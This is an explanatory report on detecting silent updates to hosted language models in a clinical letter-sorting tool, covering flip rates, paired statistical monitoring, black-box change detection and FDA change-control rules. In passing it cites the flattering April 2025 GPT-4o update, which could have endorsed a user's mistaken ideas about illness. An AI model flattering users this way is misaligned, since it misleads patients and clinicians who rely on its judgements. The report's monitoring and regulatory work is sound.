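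Suppose the manufacturer runs the new model on its 1,000 test letters. The new model gets 60 of the 900 letters that the old one sorted correctly wrong, and it gets 80 of the 100 that the old one missorted right. It therefore sorts 900 − 60 + 80 = 920 letters correctly, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The negative flip rate is 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. Altogether, 140 letters have a different result, for a net gain of 20 correctly sorted letters.

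Suppose that 100 of the letters are about children, and the old model sorted 90 of those correctly. The new model gets 35 of those 90 wrong but correctly sorts 5 of the 10 that the old model missed, so it gets 60 right.

| Letters | Old model right | Lost | Gained | New model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about children | 90 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 90% to 60% |
| 900 about adults | 810 | 25 | 75 | 860 | 90% to 95.6% |
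| All 1,000 | 900 | 60 | 80 | 920 | 90% to 92% |

Children account for more than half of the lost letters but only a tenth of the test, so their results barely affect the total. A general hospital that looked only at the overall score would accept the update, and the tool would then get four in ten letters about children wrong. McKinney and colleagues advise deciding before the test which groups to report separately. A manufacturer that searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that looks bad by chance.

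Refusing the update also causes errors, since the old model gets 80 letters wrong that the new one would sort correctly. In this example, the manufacturer could do better than either model alone by sending letters about children to the old version and all others to the new one. Together they would get 90 + 860 = 950 right. Sheng and Lu tried a related approach, in which software sends a case back to the old model if it looks likely to flip. Their warning signals require access to the model's internal calculations, which users of hosted models do not have, whereas a rule based on age needs only the patient's date of birth. Both approaches stop working when the provider retires the old version.

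Flips on this scale occur in practice. Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small open-weight models. The old versions solved between 121 and 296 of a standard set of programming problems, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. These were not simply the hardest problems or those on which the old model had been least confident, so a manufacturer can't protect itself by checking only borderline letters after an update.

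The flip rate also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a loss rate of 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with one that made the model work through a list of criteria. The same update could therefore affect two hospitals quite differently if their tools used different prompts.

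Chen and colleagues found that 12.2% of GPT-4's answers on a medical exam changed between March and June 2023, while accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points. If every changed answer was either a gain or a loss, about 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. Both figures are lower if some answers changed from one wrong option to another. Run-to-run variation also accounts for part of the change. On an opinion survey, answers from two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

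### Whether a silent update has harmed a patient

These studies scored answers against a key, a guideline or an expert's judgement, so they do not settle whether anyone has traced documented patient harm to a silent update. To do that convincingly, an investigator would have to link the injury to a particular wrong output and then show that the previous version would have got it right. The second step requires running the original letter through the old model, which is impossible once the provider has withdrawn it.

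A model update could plausibly harm patients. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* cites the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which could have endorsed a user's mistaken idea about an illness as readily as any other idea. In the referral tool, an update might move a letter about a persistent cough from the urgent pile to the routine one, and a patient with lung cancer might then wait four months for an appointment. Any incident report would probably describe a delayed diagnosis, and the person filing it may not know that a language model sorted the letter, let alone which version did. In Epstein's experience, practices that use AI products rarely learn which model those products use.

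The numbers at any one hospital would also be small. If 20 urgent letters arrive each week and the tool misses 4% of them, it misses about four letters every five weeks. If an update doubles the rate to 8%, it misses about eight. The four extra patients would be spread across several specialties, and some would come to no harm because a doctor rang the hospital or the patient went to the emergency department. The others might not learn the consequences until months later. No single clinic would be likely to notice a pattern, although the update could be having the same effect at every hospital using the tool.

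Even a clinic that noticed a change in performance would have to rule out population drift and other local causes. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, names new analysers and report formats as other possible causes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) had similar trouble finding a cause in a small programming test, reported in *Test Before You Deploy*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security check. They suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure but could not rule out chance.

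Researchers looking for such changes face the same obstacle. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* tested consumer AI models on the same X-rays in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers chose a one-month gap because vendors often update such products without notice within that time. But users of consumer products cannot lock a version or see which build they have, so nobody could match a changed reading to a particular update.

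Published clinical evidence often omits the model version too. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) criticises a review of language models in mental health care for pooling results under the name "GPT-4", which covered several snapshots that behaved differently. Many of the studies in the review had not reported when they ran their tests. *Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) agrees that one name can cover different models, and says the review recorded versions and dates wherever the studies gave them. Under the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline, researchers are now asked to state the model's name, version and snapshot date. An incident report with the same details would at least let an investigator check whether a cluster of missed letters began on the day the model changed.

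## Detecting a change that nobody announced

To check whether missed letters began on the day the model changed, somebody has to know the date. If the provider doesn't announce it, the manufacturer can detect the change by sending the model the same inputs repeatedly and comparing the outputs. The hospital can also monitor the tool's live output, though this is slower and less reliable.

### A reference set run on a schedule

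A reference set is a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers. The manufacturer of the referral tool might use 400 of the letters that specialists sorted for its validation, 360 of which the tool got right. It would then:

1. store the tool's answer to every letter, with the date, model name, prompt and settings;
2. send the same letters through the tool every night or every week, using the same account and cloud platform as the hospitals do;
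3. compare the new answers with the stored ones, letter by letter;
4. investigate if the difference is too large to be chance.

The route in step 2 matters because a fault can affect one platform and spare another, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a paper on monitoring AI products, puts the price of one call to a strong model with roughly a page of text at about $0.0016. At that price, running 400 letters through the model costs about 62 cents a night. The specialists' time costs far more, and they have to sort the letters again whenever the hospital changes its criteria.

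Keeping only the borderline letters would save money, but it is risky for a clinical tool. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small open model ten times on 12,032 exam questions. It got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. They recommend dropping such questions from tests for a decline, because they add to the cost but provide little information. However, when they tested a heavily compressed version of the model, about one in seven of the answers that changed between right and wrong were on questions they would have dropped.

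### Testing a fall from 360 to 344

Suppose one night the tool gets 344 of the 400 letters right, down from 360. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%, and the manufacturer needs to know whether chance could explain the drop.

The usual test for two independent samples divides the difference, 0.04, by its standard error, √(0.88 × 0.12 × 2/400) = 0.023. The result is 1.74, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if nothing had changed. The manufacturer would not raise an alarm under the common 5% standard.

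But that test assumes two separate batches of letters, so it allows for the possibility that the second batch was harder. Here the letters are the same both times, so McNemar's test (1947) can count only those whose result changed. There are 24 negative flips and 8 gains. The other 368 letters have the same result both times, so they are no evidence of a change. If the model is unchanged, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 32 flips should split roughly 16 to 16. The test statistic is (24 − 8)²/(24 + 8) = 256/32 = 8.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the same two scores now look like strong evidence of a decline.

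Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test that checks only whether the model has become worse. Its p-value here is the chance of getting at least 24 heads in 32 fair coin tosses, about 0.0035.

The number of flips alone is a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. Rerunning an unchanged model, or moving it to different hardware or serving software, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results with no significant loss of accuracy. That would be 5 to 11 letters out of 400. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of results and was no worse overall, while another flipped 9.0% and was clearly worse because its losses outnumbered its gains.

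Pairing also reduces the number of letters needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items. With Kotawala's formula and the flip rate in this example, the manufacturer needs about 385 letters for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point fall. Ignoring the pairing would raise that to about 1,030. Detecting a one-point fall at the same flip rate would take about 6,300 letters, more than most manufacturers could get specialists to sort.

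An increase in missed urgent letters is even harder to detect. If only 40 of the 400 letters are urgent, and the new model misses four more of them and catches none that the old model missed, sensitivity falls by ten percentage points. The exact test gives a probability of 1 in 16 (about 0.06), which is too high to trigger an alarm. A reference set should therefore contain a much higher proportion of urgent letters than the hospital's ordinary post.

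### Eighteen false alarms a year

A nightly test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if nothing changes. After investigating that many, staff may well ignore a real one.

Li shows that repeated testing can produce many false alarms. A test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change.

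The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each night's p-value must fall below 0.05/365, or about 0.00014, so the McNemar statistic must exceed about 14.5 instead of 3.84. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to at most 5%. But the fall from 360 to 344 gives a statistic of only 8.0, so it no longer triggers an alarm. With 32 flips, the split would have to be at least 27 to 5 to trigger one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes in general terms the same trade-off between controlling false alarms and keeping the delay before detection short.

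A second reference set gives a better compromise. The manufacturer holds back another 400 letters and runs them only when the first set raises an alarm. If the two sets' errors are independent, false alarms fall to 365 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one a year.

Li uses a method designed for continuous checking, which works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the manufacturer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets half its money that each flip will be a loss. A loss multiplies the money by 1.5 and a gain halves it. If losses and gains are equally likely, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the manufacturer checks. After 24 losses and 8 gains, the manufacturer has about $66. Evidence accumulates from night to night, so a decline too small to detect in one night can eventually trigger the alarm.

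The bet is fair only if an unchanged model is as likely to lose a letter as to gain one, which may not be true with a single stored baseline. If the model usually gets five borderline letters wrong but happened to get them right on the first day, they will look like losses in every later test. The manufacturer can avoid this by recording many baseline runs and comparing each new run with a different one. A year of weekly tests needs 52 baseline runs, which would cost about $32 at Li's price.

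Tools that write summaries are harder to monitor because someone has to grade the text. Many companies use another AI model as the grader, and its provider may change that model too. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-graded texts and have the AI grader regrade them at regular intervals. Since the texts never change, a shift in the AI's grades must come from the grader. In Li's tests, this method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs after a version change, and in 110 of 120 runs after someone gave the grader stricter instructions. The tests used general texts, and nobody has reported the same test on clinical summaries.

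### Comparing outputs without an answer key

A model can change without much effect on its score, and a manufacturer may still want to know. Black-box tests check for any difference in the model's replies, so specialists don't have to sort letters first.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, in which the tester stores several replies to each of a set of prompts and later collects new replies to the same prompts. Software counts how often two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If the model has not changed, an old reply should match a new one about as well as two old replies match each other. The software then shuffles the old and new replies together many times, repeating the calculation each time, to estimate how large a gap chance could produce.

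The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or a hidden watermark, using about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than $1.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to services claiming to offer well-known models, cautions that a pass covers only the prompts tested and does not certify that the service is genuine. A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a defence that uses prompts resembling ordinary traffic. Referral letters already do, but the tester also needs full access to a reference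 copy of the model, which providers of closed models do not give.

Later methods cut the cost enough for hourly checks.

| Method | What the tester sends and reads | Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts; up to 50 tokens of each reply | $146 | Too expensive to run often on many services |
| Log-probability tracking | One letter of the alphabet; the model's scores for the first token | $0.14 | Most services do not return the scores |
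| Border inputs | Five prompts with near-tied replies; the first token | $2.20 | Needs a temperature at or near zero |

**Log-probability tracking** reads the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. These scores vary slightly between runs, so the test compares their averages. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. It found none in OpenAI's 19 services, which included a dated GPT-4o snapshot, but it found one in a GPT-4o service on Microsoft's Azure. This is some evidence that snapshots do not change, but it concerns models from 2025. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

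**Border inputs** are prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one token appears every time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected an old Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. The researchers tested only cheap services and found at least one border input on 78% of those they searched.

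Both methods depend on what the provider exposes, so neither would work as designed on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which offers no token scores or temperature setting.

They are also too sensitive to serve as safety tests. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of extra training, which may not affect any referral letter. But a prompt consisting of the letter "x" would not reveal a new safety filter that blocks letters about dangerous infections. It makes sense to check the model hourly with these methods and run the 400 letters whenever the results change, as well as once a week regardless.

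### What clinicians can notice

Unlike stored letters, live monitoring covers the patients arriving now. The tool can log how often it marks a letter urgent, how often clinicians overrule it, how long the model's replies take and how many of those replies it cannot read. A jump in unreadable replies would reveal a changed label format within hours. A drop in urgent marks is harder to interpret, because the patients may have changed.

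Clinicians mostly see the letters that the tool marked urgent, so they will catch false alarms more readily than misses. To find misses, somebody has to reread letters from the routine pile. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends a similar check, in which radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had called normal. It warns that reports of adverse events are unlikely to be enough, since staff rarely file them for medical devices.

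A single hospital could need months of rereading to be confident that a tool had changed, because it would find so few missed urgent letters. Suppose 200 letters arrive each week, 20 of them urgent, and a consultant rereads 50 of the roughly 180 in the routine pile. If the tool misses 4% of urgent letters, the consultant will find a missed one about every four or five weeks. If an update doubles the miss rate, the consultant will find one about every two weeks.

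People also become worse at monitoring a tool as they come to trust it. Kellogg and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, among the reasons reviewers may miss errors. They add that staff who lose practice may struggle when the hospital switches off a failing tool, and suggest that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to set warning and stop thresholds in advance and to plan how to go back to the previous version.

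### Release gates

*Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti and colleagues, combines these checks into a procedure for deciding whether to accept a new model. The company using the model first writes "production contracts", which are measurable rules for how the model must behave. It groups its tests by type of risk and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" then blocks the update if any group's score falls below its threshold.

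For the referral tool, a contract might require the model to mark at least 95% of urgent letters and to write a readable label every time.

The evidence for the method is thin. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, with three to five runs each, through the chat website, where they could not lock a version. Results were mostly stable on tasks involving databases and passwords, but models often failed tasks requiring a strict output format, for example when one model wrapped its answers in extra data. This difference supports scoring risks separately. But they chose their thresholds by intuition, tested no clinical tasks and did not measure whether a gate prevents harm. They also did not establish how many runs are enough to call a model stable.

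A gate can keep the tool on the old snapshot instead of a new one. But if the model is updated silently under the same name, the update has already reached patients by the time the test runs, so the gate can only switch the tool off or send letters to a fallback.

### Monitoring by capability

A hospital with dozens of AI tools can't easily build a reference set for each. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tools by the task the model performs, such as summarising or translating, and pools warning signs within each group.

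A hospital might use one model in three tools that write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients. Each tool might occasionally leave something out, too rarely to attract attention. By pooling reports from all three, the hospital could find that omissions occur when the input is very long, and that a single fix works for every tool.

Pooling results across tools can make a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose each of three tools has 8 negative flips and 3 gains. Each gives a McNemar statistic of 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.13, which is unremarkable. Pooled, they have 24 negative flips and 9 gains, which gives a statistic of 6.8 and a p-value of about 0.009. However, pooling can hide a fault in one tool. In Kübler and colleagues' simulations, the pooled test worked best when a decline affected many tasks, and a test that picked out the worst task worked better when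 only one had declined.

The hospital is hypothetical, and Kellogg and colleagues present no trial of their proposal. They say hospitals still need to work out how often to test and what should count as an alarm. They would still monitor the riskiest tools individually, and they want any AI grader to be validated too. Pooling works only if the hospital knows which of its tools share a model.

### Whether monitoring makes notice unnecessary

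If manufacturers can detect changes themselves, model providers might argue that announcements are unnecessary. The FDA has raised the idea of accepting less evidence before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, which would make detection more important.

Monitoring is worthwhile even where providers give notice. A provider cannot announce a fault it hasn't found, and it may wrongly expect a change to be too small to mention, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. But monitoring is a poor substitute for notice, mainly because it detects a change only after patients have been exposed to it. Suppose 50 hospitals use the referral tool and each receives 20 urgent letters a week. If an update doubles the miss rate from 4% to 8%, the tool misses 40 more urgent letters every week. A weekly test might not run until seven days after the change. If its reference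 set has only 40 urgent letters, the test would probably show just one or two extra misses, too few to raise an alarm.

Rare failures are harder to catch. If an update breaks the tool for one letter in 1,000, a set of 400 letters has only about a 33% chance of containing at least one affected letter, and a single changed result would look like ordinary variation.

The work also falls most heavily on small hospitals. To detect a four-point fall among its own patients, a hospital needs roughly 385 sorted letters, whether it has 25 beds or 1,000. At two minutes a letter, one specialist would spend about 13 hours sorting them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* found that 61% of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models checked accuracy on their own data, and that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas did so less often than well-resourced ones. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital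 Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning in 2024 evaluated and monitored it after installation. Those figures count any monitoring at all, so presumably fewer hospitals would notice a four-point fall.

The manufacturer can spare hospitals much of this work by running one reference set for all its customers, though that set may not represent a small hospital's patients. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that small organisations settle for simple sampling and manual review. They also propose that institutions using the same models pool their monitoring, which would require standard records of AI use but no sharing of patient data.

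Contracts may restrict outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Most of these clauses are aimed at competitors and probably don't prevent a manufacturer from checking its own tool, but Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking more broadly. A careful manufacturer would get written permission.

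With advance notice, the manufacturer would still need to run all of these tests, but could run them before the switch. Running the 400 letters costs 62 cents either way, but if the new model fails before the switch, the hospitals can stay on the old one.

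## Which changes need permission in the United States

Even if the June model passes every test, the manufacturer of the referral tool may need the FDA's permission to switch to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. A manufacturer making an important change generally has to apply again, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan for that change. These rules apply only if the referral tool counts as a medical device, and some clinical software does not.

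### The default rule

Many devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", and before any major change in its intended use. The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. The threshold is lower for devices that need the stricter premarket approval (PMA), where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplementary application, with some exceptions.

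The manufacturer decides whether a change needs the FDA's permission. If it concludes that the change does not, it writes down its reasoning, keeps the record on file and goes ahead. An FDA investigator can ask to see the record later. The manufacturer must still test the change under the FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. In a note added to its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the FDA calls the standard's requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

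The word "could" makes the rule strict. If the manufacturer's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must still apply even if later test results are good. The rule also covers improvements, so a new model that raises the referral tool's score from 900 to 920 may need clearance, as may one that lowers it.

The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, rather than with the version before it. Suppose the cleared tool marks 96% of urgent letters, and three model changes lower that to 95%, 94% and 93%. Each drop might look too small to matter, but the last version is three percentage points worse than the one the FDA reviewed.

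### How the FDA draws the line for software

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns the rule into four main questions. The last column applies them to a move from the March model to the June model.

| Question | If yes | The June model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | Document it | No |
| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Document it | No |
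| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control, or call for a new or changed control to prevent such harm? | New 510(k) likely | Probably |
| Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) likely | Yes |

Significant harm includes any injury that needs professional treatment, so a delayed cancer diagnosis qualifies. The answer to the third question might be "no" if a nurse already rereads every routine letter on the day it arrives, because that check would also catch the new model's mistakes. A "yes" to the fourth question is harder to avoid, because the tool is intended for sorting letters and the model does the sorting.

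In one of the FDA's examples, a patient monitor contains another company's module for measuring blood oxygen. The supplier releases a new version, and the manufacturer has to edit the monitor's software to work with it. The manufacturer can document the change without submitting a new 510(k), because the new module meets the same specifications for collecting and processing data. In another example, a manufacturer changes the algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. That requires a new 510(k), because it changes the alarm's sensitivity and specificity.

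Moving to the June model is much closer in effect to the heart-rhythm algorithm than to the oxygen module, although it resembles the oxygen module in that a supplier has a new version and the manufacturer edits one line of code. The FDA also says that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because it may affect performance indirectly. A new set of model weights is arguably a complete rewrite.

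Repairs can also be hard to classify. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed the way it encoded images for two models. If the fault had caused a tool to fall below its cleared specification, the fix might have restored it, which would be a "yes" to the second question. But for a manufacturer that had validated its tool while the fault was present, the fix would have moved the tool away from the version it tested.

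The regulation covers a device that "is about to be significantly changed", which presupposes that the manufacturer knows about the change beforehand. If the referral tool calls an alias and the provider redirects that alias to another snapshot, the manufacturer may be selling a device that the FDA has not cleared, without having decided to change it. Pinning a snapshot gives the manufacturer time to decide whether to apply for clearance, but the manufacturer would face the same decision each time the provider retired a snapshot.

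### Permission in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer ask the FDA once for permission to make changes it expects to make later. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

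Section 515C applies to every kind of device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued on 4 December 2024, explains what the agency wants to see for AI devices. FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 under the same title and kept its three-part structure. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls the December version "initial guidance", but that version was already final. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the law.

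A plan is optional, as FDA officials stressed in a January 2025 webinar (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025, transcript). If the manufacturer and the FDA cannot agree on a proposed plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device without it.

**The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer should give the reason for each change and say how often it expects to make it. It should also state whether software or a person will install the change, and whether every site will get the same version.

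**The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the new version. If a change fails the test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a broken network connection.

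**The impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination with the others. It also explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. A manufacturer that keeps its own model files can do this easily, but an original model hosted by another company may no longer exist. For the referral tool, the manufacturer can instead use the original model's stored answers to the test letters, but it will have no such answers for letters it adds later.

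*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a change made to Fibresolve under a real plan. The device helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The paper reports that the updated version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original and perform no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The plan covered retraining the device's own model, so the developers could control both the training and the test data.

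### What a plan cannot cover

By law, a change made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally expects the device to stay within its indications for use as well, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. Exceptions are possible, such as a change that allows use with an additional device.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must file a new submission before advertising that ability. In another example, the plan for software that analyses skin lesions allows the manufacturer to support new smartphones but not to release a version for patients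 to use themselves.

For the referral tool, a plan might cover a model that sorts the same letters more accurately, but it would not cover using the tool to suggest diagnoses or tell patients how long they can safely wait. This limit is harder to enforce with a general language model, because the June model may start adding a likely diagnosis to its answers unasked. The FDA warned in 2024 that the limits of a device's intended use can be hard to confirm when it is uncertain what a generative model will produce. The referral tool can reduce the problem by accepting only two labels from the model and discarding any other text.

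The manufacturer must also follow the method in its plan. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard than the plan specified. The manufacturer therefore needs a new submission.

Departing from a plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek its seizure or a court order against its sale. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the August edition.

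### What hospitals learn about an update

The FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has an authorised plan for changes and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, what data and testing supported it, and how the device now performs. It should leave out unreleased changes, because users might think they already have them. The public summary of the device should outline the planned changes, the tests they must pass and how users will hear about them.

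The plan has its own title and version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorising the device. If a device must carry a unique device identifier on its label, a new version of the device needs a new identifier. Investigators could then use the identifier in an incident report to find the model snapshot, if the manufacturer has recorded which snapshot each version used.

The FDA also suggests questions for manufacturers to consider, including how users will see the version when they review an output, whether users can read the new labelling before an update or opt out of the update, and whether the manufacturer has a plan to reverse it. The FDA sets no minimum notice period. Even if a hospital had the right to refuse an update to a hosted model, it could not keep using the old snapshot once the provider had retired it.

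### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) says that 90% of the plans in the study reported a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Among the plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% messages in the software, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes, with some using more than one. So the manufacturers of only about ten of the 794 devices publicly promised in their plans to write to users, though others may do so without promising it.

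Dabek and colleagues call the low take-up a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and they could not identify why the rest had not. Some manufacturers may have no change in mind that is specific enough to describe.

### A draft entry for the referral tool

The entry below would let the manufacturer replace one pinned snapshot with another. The numbers are illustrative. The FDA's examples use placeholders such as x% and z% for thresholds, but a finished plan should give specific values wherever possible.

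| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Replace the pinned snapshot with a later named snapshot from the same model provider, at most twice a year. A named employee approves each change. The tool never calls an alias. |
| Limits | The intended use, the patients covered and the two labels, "urgent" and "routine", stay the same. |
| Preparation | The manufacturer may adapt the prompt using 500 separate letters. It then freezes the prompt and all settings before the test. |
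| Test set | 600 urgent and 600 routine letters from at least 20 hospitals, sorted by specialists. Staff who work on the prompt cannot see them. |
| Urgent letters | The test must rule out, with 95% confidence, a fall in sensitivity of 2 percentage points or more from the cleared version. |
| Routine letters | The test must rule out, with 95% confidence, a fall in specificity of 3 points or more. |
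| Subgroups | The test set includes 100 urgent letters from each of four groups: children, patients over 75, scanned letters and letters under 100 words. In each group, the new snapshot may miss at most 3 more than the cleared version. |
| Unreadable replies | The tool sends any letter without a valid label to a booking clerk. |
| Failure | The manufacturer records the result and keeps the old snapshot. It may retest the same snapshot only if the cause lay outside the planned change. |
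| Notice | Hospitals receive the old and new results, including those for each subgroup, 30 days before the switch. |
| Rollback | The manufacturer switches only if the old snapshot will remain available for another 90 days. It goes back within an hour if the weekly reference set raises an alarm and a second set confirms it. If neither snapshot is usable, staff sort the letters by hand. |

The threshold for urgent letters is stricter than it may look. Suppose the cleared version marked 576 of the 600 urgent letters, or 96%. The new snapshot misses 16 of those but catches 8 that the old one missed, so it marks 568, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. McNemar's test gives (16 − 8)²/24 = 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.10, so a manufacturer monitoring the tool with this test would not raise an alarm.

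The new snapshot nevertheless fails. The standard error of the fall is √(24 − 8²/600)/600, or about 0.8 points, so the upper limit with 95% confidence is 1.3 + 1.645 × 0.8, or about 2.7 points, which is above the 2 points allowed. If the snapshot had lost 13 letters and gained 10, the upper limit would have been 1.8 points and it would have passed. Unlike monitoring, which is used to find evidence that the tool has become worse, a test before release should require evidence that it has not.

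This strictness will block some good models. If a new snapshot is exactly as sensitive as the old one and flips 4% of urgent letters, it has about a 79% chance of passing this threshold. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 860 urgent letters. The subgroup limits add more false failures. With the same flip rate, an equally good snapshot would exceed the limit in a given group about 4% of the time, and in at least one of four independent groups about 15% of the time.

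The entry restricts retesting because repeated attempts would make a worse snapshot more likely to pass. A snapshot that is truly 2 points worse has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

If the new snapshot fails to meet the threshold when the provider is about to retire the old one, the manufacturer cannot safely make the change it has permission to make. It could try another snapshot that the entry covers, apply to the FDA for permission to make a different change, or let the hospitals sort letters by hand. The 90-day condition at least requires it to begin testing well before the retirement date.

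### Changes that the provider designs

The draft entry cannot describe the next snapshot, because the provider may not have built it when the FDA reviews the plan. The provider may also never disclose what data it used or what it altered. Such an entry may therefore not be specific enough. The FDA's list of suitable changes does not include replacing another company's model, though the agency says the list is incomplete. In all six of the agency's example devices, the manufacturer makes the changes to the AI.

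One argument for accepting the entry is that nobody knows a new model's weights in advance, even when a manufacturer retrains its own model. An ordinary retraining plan specifies the method and the required result. The FDA is also willing to consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and it suggests limiting what those updates may do.

In the FDA's skin-lesion example, the plan sets minimum camera specifications for future smartphones without naming them, and requires the software to reach a set level of performance on each new phone. The phone's maker does not have to explain how it designed the camera. The agency also lists updates to operating systems and cloud infrastructure, which other companies usually supply, among the changes that may suit a plan.

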